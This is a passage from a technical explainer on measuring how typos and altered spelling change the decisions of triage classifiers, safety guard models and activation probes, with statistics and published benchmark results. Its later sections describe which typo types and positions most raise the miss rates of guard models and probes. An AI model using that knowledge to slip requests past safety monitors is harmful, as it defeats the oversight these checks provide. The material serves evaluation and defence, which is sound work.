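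*Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the test to AI models that answer questions about breast X-rays, after rewording the questions or reordering the answer options. In seven of eight combinations of model and task, reordering the options flipped significantly more answers in one direction than the other. For a Qwen model judging breast density, the imbalance was significant even though accuracy changed by only 1.8 points. A tester who examines many such combinations should expect some p-values below 0.05 by chance, so it is best to decide before the test that urgent messages will get their own comparison.

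The same calculation works for other yes-or-no outcomes. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) uses it to test whether perturbing clinical prompts changes how often all the annotators, or all the language models, agree on an answer. The pairs must always be independent. Pairs made from variants of the same message are not independent, so a tester with several variants per message should choose one at random.

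### Several variants of each message

Each added variant gives the classifier another chance to flip on a message, so the any-flip rate can rise but not fall as the tester adds variants. If every variant of every message had an independent 4.2% chance of flipping the decision, the any-flip rate would be 1 − 0.958⁵, or about 19%, with five variants and about 35% with ten. The ordinary flip rate would stay at about 4.2%, because each new variant also adds a pair to the denominator.

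Real flips are likely to cluster in messages whose scores are close to the threshold. If 50 of the 1,000 messages flip on 84% of their variants and the other 950 never flip, the flip rate is again 4.2%, but the any-flip rate levels off at 5% however many variants the tester adds. Comparing the two rates therefore shows whether flips are concentrated in a few messages or spread over many. An any-flip rate means little without the number of variants, and two such rates are comparable only if the tests used the same number.

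HELM and Dynaboard would give the triage classifier different robustness scores. Under the worst-case scoring that Liang and colleagues use in HELM, the classifier scores 92.9% if the original counts as one of the versions, because it was right both times on 929 messages. In Dynaboard, Ma and colleagues report the percentage of predictions that stay the same, which is 100% minus the flip rate, or 95.8%. The two scores differ by the 29 stable errors, which are failures in HELM but count as robust in Dynaboard. Adding variants can worsen both worst-case accuracy and the any-flip rate but can't improve either.

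Ma and colleagues' results show that a classifier can be stable and still perform poorly. They included a baseline that always returns the most common label in its training data. On hate speech, it scored 100 for robustness, while DeBERTa, the best classifier, scored 81.94. But on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, the baseline scored 54.69 and DeBERTa 81.34. Similarly, a triage system that never flags anything would have a flip rate of zero.

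On two tasks, Liang and colleagues also used pairs of texts in which a small edit changes the correct answer, and checked whether the model's answer changed too. A classifier that always gives the same answer fails this test because it gets at most one text in each pair right. For triage, a tester could include pairs such as "The bleeding has not stopped" and "The bleeding has now stopped", and count them separately from the typo pairs.

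### The control run

Some flips come from the classifier's own randomness rather than from typos. To measure these, the tester sends each original twice in a control run and counts how often the two decisions differ.

Suppose the triage classifier gives different decisions on 15 of the 1,000 originals in the control run. Randomness alone produces a flip rate of 1.5%, so the typos account for perhaps 2.7 of the 4.2 percentage points. A classifier with no random element, such as a logistic regression, should have no flips in the control run. If it has any, something else has changed between the runs, perhaps the software version.

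Subtracting the control rate gives only a rough estimate. If the classifier flags a message on 60% of runs, two runs on the unchanged text disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If typos reduce the chance of a flag to 30%, the original and the variant disagree 54% of the time. The flip rate is only six points above the control, even though the typos have halved the chance that a nurse sees the message promptly. If typos instead raise the chance of a flag to 90%, disagreement falls to 42%, below the control rate. For messages like this, it is better to run each version many times and compare how often the classifier flags it.

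Randomness in the classifier's output raises the flip rate, but if the typos have no effect, it makes harmful and correcting flips equally likely, so it doesn't create a false imbalance in McNemar's test. It also raises the any-flip rate, and more so with each extra variant. A tester who uses five variants should therefore send each original message five extra times and count the messages whose decision changes at least once.

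She and colleagues ran their guard models at temperature 0, which makes a language model choose the most probable next token each time. This removes most of the randomness, though small rounding differences on shared hardware can still change an answer. If the hospital or platform uses a higher temperature, the test should use it too, and the control run becomes more important.

### Flips by score range

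Breaking down a flip rate by the original score shows whether flips occur only in borderline cases. Pinneri and Louizos did this for six openly available guard models, using paraphrases of answers to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about toxic language. They called a score of up to 0.25 confidently unsafe, a score of at least 0.75 confidently safe, and anything in between ambiguous. Their "label flip rate" is an any-flip rate, the share of original answers for which at least one paraphrase changed the decision.

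| Guard model | Confidently safe | Ambiguous | Confidently unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.25% | 83.33% | 50.00% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.80% | 76.92% | 75.00% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 0.06% | 23.55% | 60.00% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 0.77% | 48.58% | 35.71% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.58% | 50.00% | 38.90% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.49% | 51.35% | 53.12% |

Frequent flips among ambiguous scores are expected, since a small change can move them across 0.5. The last column is more worrying because, for half of the answers that Llama Guard 3 8B scored as clearly unsafe, at least one paraphrase passed as safe.

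But Pinneri and Louizos don't say how many answers fell in each range, and some of the percentages suggest very small groups. A rate of 83.33% could be five flips out of six, or ten out of twelve. They also report that Llama Guard 3 8B flipped on 59.09% of all answers scored below 0.5, which is 13 out of 22 or a multiple of that. In a group of six answers, a single flip changes the rate by 17 points. The 0.25% in the safe range must come from at least several hundred answers, because one flip in a smaller group would give a higher percentage.

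Unequal groups also make the overall average misleading. For Llama Guard 3 8B, Pinneri and Louizos report an average flip rate of 44.53%, which gives each of the three ranges the same weight. If one answer in a hundred scored below 0.5, only about 1.1% of all answers would have flipped.

The same problem affects their evidence for a remedy. They trained the guard models to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same answer, and the average for Llama Guard 3 8B fell to 24.66%. The flip rate fell from 59.09% to 50.00% among answers scored below 0.5, but rose from 0.54% to 1.59% among the rest. If fewer than about one answer in ten scored below 0.5, both before and after training, the overall flip rate rose. Accuracy on a separate safety benchmark improved from 72.49% to 74.54%. Another version of the training, which pulled scores toward their mean, often had the lowest flip rates but reduced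 accuracy, apparently because it pushed the models toward labeling everything safe.

The flip rate within a score range can change even when no decision does. Temperature scaling, which is unrelated to the temperature setting above, corrects overconfident scores by moving them toward 0.5 but never across it. At the strength used for ShieldGemma, a score of 0.02 becomes about 0.31, so the answer moves from confidently unsafe to ambiguous but the decision stays the same. After this correction, ShieldGemma 9B's flip rate in the ambiguous range fell from 50% to 3.22%, because many stable answers had moved into that range.

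Some of the flips may also be reasonable responses to a change of meaning. One listed paraphrase turns "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access", which no longer excludes everyone, and the score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. A small language model filtered the paraphrases for equivalence. On a benchmark with human similarity ratings, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close enough in meaning to count as equivalent. Requiring at least 98% confidence raised this to 92%, but the filter then accepted fewer than 7% of the equivalent pairs.

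## When a flipped decision is a failure

Calling a flip a failure takes a further argument, and some flips turn out not to be errors at all.

### From a flip to an error

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The typos leave the correct decision unchanged, so c(x) = c(x′).
2. Only one decision is correct for this message.
3. The classifier made two different decisions, so d(x) ≠ d(x′).
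4. Therefore at least one of its decisions was wrong.

The classifier flagged the message about chest tightness in its clean form but not with typos. If the message is urgent, the classifier should have flagged the version with typos, and if it is routine, the classifier should not have flagged the clean one. The tester therefore doesn't need to ask a doctor whether the message is urgent to know that one of the decisions is wrong.

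Xu, Towey and colleagues state in *Using Metamorphic Relations to Verify and Enhance Artcode Classification* (2021), a study of image classifiers, that any program that violates a metamorphic relation must contain a fault. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni give an example from GPT-4 in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025). The model's first answer was that one sentence left open whether another was true. After a paraphrase, its answer was that the second sentence followed from the first. A tester can see that the two answers can't both be right without working out which one is.

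If a typo doesn't change what the correct decision is, a flip means that at least one of the two decisions is wrong, but we can't tell which from the flip alone. If the classifier can only flag or not flag, exactly one is wrong, and it may be the one on the clean text. With three or more classes, both can be wrong. For example, a message that should get a reply the same day might be classified as "emergency" in one version and "routine" in the other.

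For a classifier with two possible decisions, the flips also give a minimum number of errors. Each flip contains one error and each stable error contains two, so

errors on clean text + errors with typos = flips + 2 × stable errors

In the invented triage test of 1,000 messages, this is 50 + 50 = 42 + 2 × 29. A tester without labels would know only the number of flips, 42, but could still conclude that the two runs contained at least 42 errors in total, so at least one run had 21 or more. The flips set no useful upper limit, because any number of the other 958 pairs could be stable errors.

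### When the typo changes the right answer

The first premise fails if a typo changed what the message calls for. Checking the variants reduces this problem but won't remove it. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests on three language models, using 36 kinds of relation, and examined more than 900 of the violations by hand. Only 62% were real faults. The most common cause of the others was that the program generating the variants had changed the text too much or too little. In one case, it turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile.

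The 62% figure is a poor estimate for typo tests of classifiers because some of the 36 relations involved adding negations or removing keywords, and some tasks had free-text answers that software had to compare for meaning. But it shows how much a raw count can overstate the number of errors. If the same share applied to the triage test, only about 26 of the 42 flips would be errors.

Repeating the test doesn't settle whether a flipped decision is a failure. Cho and colleagues ran the violations nine more times. Among those they had examined by hand, 21% of the real faults appeared in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the violations that came from a bad change to the input. This makes sense because if a typo has changed the meaning, a good classifier should change its decision every time. Someone has to read both versions of the text to decide, and *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) describes this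 step as entirely manual in current practice, even for ordinary software.

When a typo changes the right answer, a flipped decision means that the classifier was either right both times or wrong both times, and an unchanged decision means that it was wrong exactly once. For example, if the classifier flags the message about bleeding both before and after "not" becomes "now", its decision is stable, but the second flag is a false alarm.

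In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues produced errors of this kind with images of handwritten digits. They could turn a 3 into a 5, for example, by altering 20 pixels. One classifier they tested was mathematically proven to keep the original label on 87% of the test images after any change below a certain size. The proof applied even when the change turned the digit into a different one. On altered images within the size limit, the classifier agreed with human labellers only 60% of the time when a program had made the changes and 12% of the time when people had.

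Keeping such pairs in a test can make a perfect classifier look worse than a useless one. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example. The inputs are points on a line divided into short stretches that alternate between two classes, and the permitted change is always large enough to move a point into the next stretch. A classifier that is right about every point has a worst-case error rate of 100%, compared with 50% for one that always gives the same answer. The perfect classifier does worse only because the scoring compares its answer for the moved point with the label of the original point.

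Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, recommend comparing the decision on the altered input, d(x′), with that input's correct label, c(x′). Other researchers compare d(x′) with the classifier's original decision, d(x), or with the original label, c(x). All three comparisons agree if the original decision was right and the change preserved the label. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) objects that the recommended comparison is usually impossible to measure, because altered inputs seldom have labels of their own. For patient messages, the obstacle is mostly the cost of having a nurse read and label each variant.

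### When no single decision is right

The second premise fails if both decisions are defensible. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, argue that this is common in rating tasks, because the item or the criteria may be ambiguous and people may disagree on principle. For instance, whether a comment is toxic can depend on its cultural context. They distinguish three causes of differing ratings: lapses of attention, real differences in interpretation, and having to choose one answer when two seem reasonable. They propose adding a "Maybe" option or asking for every reasonable answer.

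Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial language models as judges of toxicity. The judge selected by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for several reasonable answers.

If a message could reasonably be classified as urgent or routine, a flip caused by a typo is a defect even though neither decision is an error. For example, two patients may describe the same symptom, and one of them waits two days because she misspelt it. A nurse could justify either decision, but not basing it on the spelling. Testers should therefore record such flips as inconsistencies, separately from errors.

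Disagreement also affects which flips are harmful. Suppose two of three physicians consider a message routine and one considers it urgent. If the hospital goes by majority vote, a change from flagged to unflagged is a correcting flip. If it treats a message as urgent when even one physician does, the same change is a new miss. The hospital should choose its policy before the test so that each message has one right decision, at least for that hospital.

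Outcomes can't settle every disagreement about the correct decision. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025), a study of predicting neurological recovery after cardiac arrest, warns that some true labels are unknowable and that any choice among the plausible ones rests on assumptions nobody can verify. Similarly, if a triage nurse calls a patient at once and treatment follows, nobody learns what would have happened after a two-day wait. This is a reason to determine the correct decision from the message alone, not the outcome, though competent people may still disagree about it.

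### When nobody can read the message

Some variants are so garbled that a competent reader can't tell which decision is right. Tramèr and colleagues assign inputs that nobody can label to a "garbage class". When a patient's message is this garbled, it is often sensible to refer the decision to a person, who can try to work out the text or ask the patient to write again. A flag puts the message in the urgent queue, whereas a referral only indicates that the classifier can't decide. A guard model may have no person to refer to, but the AI system can ask the user to rephrase.

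If the classifier should flag the clean message but refer the garbled one, the premise that both versions call for the same decision is false, and a flip doesn't show that the classifier failed. Hospitals may also want it to refer readable messages that physicians still disagree about.

A classifier that referred every misspelt message to staff would never make a wrong decision on one, but staff would have to spend time deciding all of them. The tester should therefore accept a referral as correct only if human readers could not decide either, and count referrals of clear messages against the classifier.

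### Three rules for counting failures

Even when a flip does contain an error, testers can disagree about whether to call it a failure. They might count every flip, count only harmful flips, or grade flips by their consequences. Three cases show how these rules differ:

- A triage classifier overlooks an urgent message in its clean form but flags the version with typos.
- A self-harm detector in a school's chat service flags a student's message but overlooks the same message with a typo.
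- A guard model allows a nurse's question about treating an overdose but blocks it when she mistypes a word.

| Case | Every flip is a failure | Only harmful flips are failures | Flips graded by consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting flip in triage | Failure | No failure | No new harm, though the error on the clean text remains |
| New miss in self-harm detection | Failure | Failure | Severe, because a student in danger may get no help |
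| New false alarm in a guard model | Failure | Failure | Usually mild, but worse if the nurse needs the answer at once |

Counting every flip as a failure has the advantage of requiring no labels, and H2O Eval Studio already applies this rule. Even a flip from a wrong decision to a right one is evidence of a fault, because the classifier misjudged the clean message and then changed its decision in response to a typo that had no bearing on the patient's condition.

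But the rule gives a correction the same weight as a new miss. She and colleagues found that, on average, 72% of the flips by five guard models screening harmful requests went from right to wrong, so more than a quarter were corrections. A developer could also lower the flip rate by making the classifier worse. If it missed the urgent message both with and without the typo, a consistent error would replace the correction.

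Counting only harmful flips shows directly whether typos cause new errors, and the tester needs labels only for the pairs that flipped. But it has a similar loophole: if the classifier gets worse and starts missing the clean version too, the count falls by one. It also counts new misses and new false alarms as equally bad. The triage test's total of 21 would have been the same if all 21 had been new misses.

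The same kind of flip can deserve different grades in different settings, because the grade depends on what happens after the decision. If nobody else reads the school's chat, a new miss there may never be corrected. In triage, staff eventually open every message, and an AI system may refuse a dangerous request that its guard model let through. But people have to agree on the grades, and anyone who sets them after seeing the results can hide failures by grading them leniently. It helps to set the grades beforehand and publish the number of flips of each kind, so that others can apply their own grades.

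Grading flips by their possible harm is the best basis for deciding whether to use a safety-critical classifier, since that harm is what makes it safety-critical. Counting every flip is still a good way to find messages that someone should read.

### Two unsafe classifiers with good results

All three rules apply only to flips, and a classifier with very few flips can still be dangerous. A triage classifier that never flags anything has no flips, so it passes every rule, but it misses all 100 urgent messages in both versions.

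A classifier that worked as before on clean text but flagged every message with a misspelling would have no new misses. The five urgent messages it missed on clean text would become correcting flips. But all 855 routine messages it had passed would become false alarms, and the overall flip rate would be 86%. A tester who counted only new misses would still record a perfect result. Guard models can also become more likely to flag text when it contains misspellings.

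These false alarms would also endanger patients with urgent messages. Suppose 30% of the hospital's messages, urgent and routine alike, contain a misspelling. The classifier would then flag about 400 messages in every 1,000, instead of 140 if there were no misspellings. The nurses' queue would be almost three times as long, so they would reach many of the urgent messages later.

Reporting stable errors beside flips exposes the classifier that never flags anything. Zhang and colleagues give a formula that shows what flips leave out:

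robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the error rate on unaltered inputs. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right when unaltered but gets wrong after some small change. In the triage test, the boundary error is the harmful-flip rate, and the stable errors are part of the natural error.

A patient whose urgent message waits with or without a typo is no better off than one whose message waits only because of the typo. In Cho and colleagues' experiments with keyboard mistakes and common misspellings, about 33% of the models' answers to the original inputs were wrong according to the dataset labels. In total, 26% of the answers were wrong and didn't change when the typo was added, so a comparison without labels would have missed nearly four-fifths of the wrong answers. The 33% is probably too high, because some tasks have several correct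 answers and the datasets listed only one. The models were also older, including a 2023 version of GPT-4.

### Sorting the pairs

A tester can sort every pair with three questions. It is best to answer the first two before seeing the classifier's decisions. A tester who knows which pairs flipped may be tempted to dismiss the embarrassing ones as invalid.

1. Can competent readers decide what each version calls for? If they can't read it, or remain divided and the hospital has no policy for such cases, the right outcome is referral.
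2. Do both versions call for the same decision? If they don't, the pair is invalid.
3. Which of the classifier's two decisions match the correct one? The answer puts the pair in one of the five remaining groups.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends having several people grade subjective features such as harmfulness and examining their disagreements. It also advises researchers who check their own tools to randomize the order of the samples, because a sample's position can influence its rating.

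| Outcome | What the tester found | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | Readers can't settle on a decision | Leave the pair out of the error counts, report how many there are, and check that such messages reach a person |
| Invalid pair | The typo changed the correct decision | Remove the pair from the typo test, correct the program that made it, and use it to test whether the classifier notices changes of meaning |
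| New miss | The classifier caught the clean version but not the variant | Investigate it first and grade the possible harm |
| New false alarm | The classifier passed the clean version but flagged the variant | Grade the harm and check whether the classifier flags misspelt text in general |
| Correcting flip | The classifier was wrong on the clean version only | Record the error on the clean text, and don't subtract the flip from the new misses |
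| Stable error | The classifier was wrong both times | Report it beside the flips and look for a cause other than the typo |
| Stable correct decision | The classifier was right both times | Keep the pair for later versions of the classifier and try further typos |

Subtracting flips that correct errors from new misses would hide harm, because the two usually involve different people. If a typo makes the classifier miss one patient's message, that patient isn't helped when the classifier catches someone else's.

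A new miss can be hard to repair. Terragni (2026) explains in *From Untestable to Testable* that a failing test in ordinary software leads the programmer to a specific place in the code, while the cause of a language model's error may lie in billions of parameters. Developers can change the software around the model, such as its instructions, or train the model further. They could also run a spelling corrector on the text first, but it might replace a misspelt drug name with the name of another drug. Any of these repairs can cause new errors, so the tester has to rerun the whole set, including the pairs that the classifier had got right.

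### When there are no labels

Even without labels, the tester can see whether each flip went from flagged to unflagged or the other way. Every new miss is a flip from flagged to unflagged. In the triage test, 29 of the 42 flips went in that direction, of which 9 were new misses and 20 were false alarms that disappeared. A nurse who read one message from each of those 29 pairs would find all 9 new misses, because both versions of a valid pair call for the same decision. Cho and colleagues similarly propose that software find the suspicious inputs and people label only those.

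Finding stable errors requires labelling some pairs that did not flip. The triage test had 29 stable errors among 958 such pairs, so a random sample of 200 would contain about six. That is enough to show that stable errors occur, but it allows only a rough estimate of how common they are.

The share of messages that the classifier flags can also be measured without labels. She and colleagues reported this figure for guard models that screened unlabelled answers. In the triage test, it fell from 14.0% on clean text to 12.4% with typos. It would be zero in both runs for the imaginary classifier that never flags anything, and would rise from 14% to 100% for the one that flags every misspelling.

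If nobody can label anything, Terragni suggests rerunning the tests whenever the model, its instructions or the setting changes, and watching for drift in the failure rate. If the tester uses the same pairs each time, the invalid ones stay the same, so a sharp rise in flips probably means the classifier has become less stable. A fall is harder to interpret, because flips also disappear when a classifier becomes consistently wrong. A hospital can therefore use an unlabelled test to reject a classifier, but a low flip rate alone is never enough to approve one.

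## Test results for guard models and toxicity classifiers

*On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 15 classifiers on misspelt requests. Thirteen were guard models that anyone can download, and two were versions of Mistral 7B, a general language model, instructed to judge safety. The test used 100 plainly dangerous requests and 100 harmless ones. A program picked out the keywords in each request and put one typo in each keyword. It made five misspelt versions of every request: one with deletions, one with insertions, one with replacements by neighbouring keys, one with swaps and one with a mixture.

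The table gives the results for nine of the classifiers. Each group has 100 requests, so every number is both a count and a percentage. In the "worst version" column, a dangerous request counts as missed if the guard missed at least one of its misspelt versions.

| Guard model | Misses: clean | Misses: mixed typos | Misses: worst version | False alarms: clean | False alarms: mixed typos | False alarms: replacements |
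|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1 | 8 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 3 | 23 | 44 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8 | 28 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MD-Judge | 3 | 25 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28 | 40 | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 50 | 62 |
| Granite Guardian 3 8B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 27 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 19 |
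| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 12 | 27 |

Llama Guard 3 8B, made by Meta, matters most in practice because it accounted for 56% of all guard-model downloads from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, by February 2025. Bassani and Sanchez reported its errors rather than its flips, but only two combinations of flips fit those errors. The guard missed 1 dangerous request on clean text and 8 on text with typos, so there were either 7 harmful flips and no correcting flips, or 8 harmful flips and 1 correcting flip. McNemar's test gives p-values of 0.016 and 0.039 respectively, so chance is an unlikely explanation in either case.

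The miss rate rises to 20% in the worst-version column partly because each request was tried in five versions. If the misses had fallen on the requests at random, the guard would have missed about 39 of the 100 requests at least once. It missed 20, so some requests must have failed repeatedly. The miss rates on single versions, from 6% with insertions to 13% with replacements, are a better guide to what happens when a person types a request once. Even these rates are probably too high for accidental typos, because every keyword contained a typo.

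The miss rate also varied with the type of typo. Averaged over the eleven classifiers other than Granite Guardian, it was 9.5% on clean text, 15.1% with insertions, 22.5% with deletions, 26.0% with replacements and 26.2% with swaps. Swaps raised the miss rate about as much as replacements did. In Hu and colleagues' tests of general language models, swaps reduced accuracy little more than half as much as replacements. A type of typo that is mild for one kind of model may therefore not be mild for a guard model.

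### Guards that flag misspellings

IBM's four Granite Guardian models missed almost no dangerous requests. The oldest small one, Granite Guardian 3 2B, missed none in any misspelt version, but it flagged half of the harmless requests with mixed typos, compared with 3% when they were clean. At least 47 harmless requests must have become new false alarms.

A guard can catch misspelt dangerous requests because it recognises the words despite the typos, or because it treats misspelling as a sign of danger. Only its results on harmless requests can show which, and for this model they suggest the second. Its false-alarm rate is about halfway to that of a classifier that flags every misspelt request. The other three Granite models did better, with false-alarm rates of 10% to 12% for mixed typos and 19% to 27% for replacements.

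Suppose a guard model receives 10,000 misspelt requests, 100 of them dangerous. At the error rates for mixed typos, Granite Guardian 3.1 2B would miss 1 dangerous request but flag 990 harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 8B would miss 8 dangerous requests but flag few or perhaps no harmless ones.

Bassani and Sanchez warn against reading their good results as evidence of general robustness. The dangerous requests they tested were blatant, and a guard that catches those despite typos may still miss subtler ones. All the requests were in English, and they did not test commercial moderation services. The models are also old. The first Llama Guard came out in 2023, and Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and the first Granite Guardian models came out in 2024.

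### Newer guards and other languages

Tests of newer guards show the same two problems, at least in Russian. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) compared their own new guard with 14 others on clean and altered requests in Russian. They matched dangerous requests with harmless ones on the same topic, such as drugs and pharmacology. The eight kinds of alteration included all capitals, all lower case, informal rewriting and text typed with the wrong keyboard layout. The results therefore concern irregular text in general, not just typos.

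| Guard model | Miss rate: clean | Miss rate: altered | False-alarm rate: clean | False-alarm rate: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 8% | 15% | 3% | 5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 10% | 21% | 3% | 3% |
| SingGuard-2B | 12% | 24% | 1% | 4% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Content-Safety | 10% | 16% | 9% | 11% |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 5% | 13% | 2% | 13% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 43% | 38% | 2% | 8% |
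| Llama Guard 4 12B | 38% | 16% | 7% | 24% |

Twelve of the 15 guards missed more of the altered requests than of the clean ones, by 6 to 19 percentage points. The other three, all Llama Guard models, missed fewer when requests were altered but flagged more harmless ones. Llama Guard 4's false-alarm rate more than tripled. Like Granite Guardian, the model may be reacting to the irregular spelling, though its makers' choice of languages could also play a part. Russian isn't among the eight languages Llama Guard 3 officially supports, which would help explain why it missed 43% of clean Russian requests but only 1% of the blatant English ones.

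HiveTraceGuard-Pro had the lowest miss rates of the 15 on both clean and altered requests, but its false-alarm rate rose from 2% to 13%. The rate was highest, at 26.2%, on text typed in the wrong keyboard layout, as when a Russian typist forgets to switch the keyboard back from English. Its makers had trained it on both dangerous and harmless examples with altered spelling, which can help keep a guard from treating odd spelling as a sign of danger, but this was evidently not enough for wrong-layout text.

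The comparison calls for caution because the makers of one of the guards tested ran it themselves, on a test set they had written and used during development. Five of the eight alterations also appeared in that guard's training data. Nobody outside the team has reproduced the results.

The clean and altered requests are also not fully paired. Eight alterations each of about 795 originals would be enough to produce the 6,355 altered requests, but the clean set contains 4,579, so most clean requests apparently have no altered counterpart. The two sets also differ in their mix of dangerous and harmless requests, which makes the study's F1 scores misleading for comparing them. Llama Guard 4's F1 rose from 0.49 on clean requests to 0.78 on altered ones, even though it flagged far more of the harmless requests. The separate miss and false-alarm rates are safer to compare.

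A Polish test shows how much a guard's training can matter. In *PL-Guard*, Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025) collected 900 items, with 200 safe ones and 50 for each of 14 kinds of hazard. They then made between 1 and 20 changes to each item, including keyboard typos, scanning errors and missing accents. They measured macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe items.

The most stable classifier was HerBERT, a small Polish language model that Krasnodębska and colleagues trained on their own hand-labelled data. It scored 0.927 on clean text and 0.913 on altered text. Llama Guard 3 8B, as Meta released it, fell from 0.840 to 0.753. GPT-4.1, with one example of each hazard in its instructions, fell from 0.841 to 0.542.

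More training data did not always help. Adding a large amount of translated data raised HerBERT's score on clean text from 0.927 to 0.935 but lowered its score on altered text from 0.913 to 0.879. A developer who looked only at the clean scores would have chosen the less robust version. Compared with training on the hand-labelled data alone, adding the same translated data raised Llama Guard 3 8B's score from 0.889 to 0.938 on clean text and from 0.782 to 0.814 on altered text.

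Macro F1 doesn't show which kind of error increased. Llama Guard's score of 0.753 could mean that it missed about 197 of the test set's 700 unsafe items and raised no false alarms, or that it caught every unsafe item but flagged about 118 of the 200 safe ones.

The PL-Guard items also differ from the text a guard model handles in ordinary use. Most were AI-written answers, which rarely contain typos. The number of changes did not depend on an item's length, so twenty changes could be scattered across a long answer or make a single sentence hard to read.

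### Probes that read a model's internal state

Some AI companies use a probe, a kind of classifier that needs less computation. It takes as input a language model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally while it processes a text. The model has to process the user's request anyway, so the probe adds little work.

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) of the security company Zenity tested how ordinary typing errors affect probes. They trained probes to separate malicious requests from benign ones, using 168,440 texts from 29 public datasets. Their basic probe reads the activations of Llama 3.1 8B only at the marker that ends the user's message.

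They then added up to five errors to each test message: a neighbouring-key typo in the last word, another in an earlier word, a misplaced capital, a full stop in place of a question mark, and a missing or extra full stop at the end. This changed 3.3 characters on average. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probe missed 2.6% of malicious texts before the errors were added and 14.6% afterwards.

The probe's AUC (area under the curve), a common summary measure, fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The AUC covers every false-alarm rate from 0% to 100%, but this probe would operate in only a very small part of that range. A 12-percentage-point drop in detection at every false-alarm rate between 0% and 1% would lower the AUC by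 only 0.0012.

### Why a new threshold was not enough

Typos hardly changed most scores. The median change for malicious texts was close to zero, but the worst-affected 5% lost about 0.49 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. Many of these texts then scored in the same range as benign texts, so no threshold could fully separate the two groups. A lower threshold would have solved the problem if typos had lowered all scores by the same amount.

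David and colleagues set the threshold separately for clean and altered text, so that 1% of benign texts raised a false alarm in each case. The 85.4% detection rate on altered texts therefore already reflects recalibration. Allowing false alarms on 5% of benign texts raised that rate to 96.7%, still below the original 97.4%. Restoring the original rate would mean accepting more than five times as many false alarms.

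This also means the 12-point loss isn't a flip rate. A paired test keeps the threshold fixed, as a company would if it set the threshold on clean text and then deployed the probe. Benign scores also shifted somewhat, mostly upward, so with a fixed threshold the false-alarm rate could rise above 1%.

### Why the position of a typo matters

A model's activations at each point in a text form a long list of numbers, or vector. David and colleagues measured how far a typo rotates this vector. At the misspelt word, a single wrong letter rotated it by 43 to 56 degrees on average, depending on the model (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B or Gemma 4 E4B). About ten tokens later, the effect was below 15% of its original size.

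A probe that reads only the end of the message is therefore most sensitive to errors near the end. A neighbouring-key typo ten tokens before the reading point turned the arrow there by 4.7 degrees. Replacing the final question mark with a full stop turned it by 7.9 degrees, and replacing it with a slash turned it by 26.4 degrees. In the chest-tightness message, a typo in "chest" at the start would probably disturb such a probe less than a typo in the last word, even though "chest" matters far more to a nurse.

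*Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't*, Zenity Labs' own account of the study, compares the effect of a typo, 43 to 56 degrees, with the angle between two unrelated requests, which is only 34.6 degrees. This exaggerates the typo's effect because the angles were measured at different positions. David and colleagues list the 34.6 degrees among their measurements at the end of the message, where every request has the same marker. The 43 to 56 degrees were measured at the misspelt word itself, where the tokens differ, so some difference is expected.

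The table compares the repairs. Each figure is the change in the detection rate at 1% false alarms, in percentage points.

| Probe | Errors mostly near the end | Typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the end marker only | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Averages the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Small neural network, averaged over all tokens | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Gives more weight to some tokens (attention) | −0.5 | −3.8 |
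| Uses the strongest signals among all tokens | −0.5 | −3.9 |
| Reads the end marker, trained on text with errors | −3.7 | Not reported |
| Reads the end of a short added text | −0.6 | Not reported |

A more complex classifier that read the same single point lost 12.5 percentage points, about as much as the basic probe. Reading the whole message nearly removed the loss from errors near the end, because the few disturbed tokens had little influence on the total. When every second word contained a typo, a plain average over the message worked less well because clean tokens were no longer the majority, and the small neural network performed worst. Methods that could give some tokens more weight than others performed better.

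Training on text with errors recovered about 70% of the loss without lowering detection on clean text. The most effective repair for the basic probe was to add a fixed, neutral text of about 30 tokens after the user's message and read the activations at its end, where the effect of a typo has mostly faded. The system discards the added text before the model answers, so the answer doesn't change. The repair took less than 4 milliseconds for a single request.

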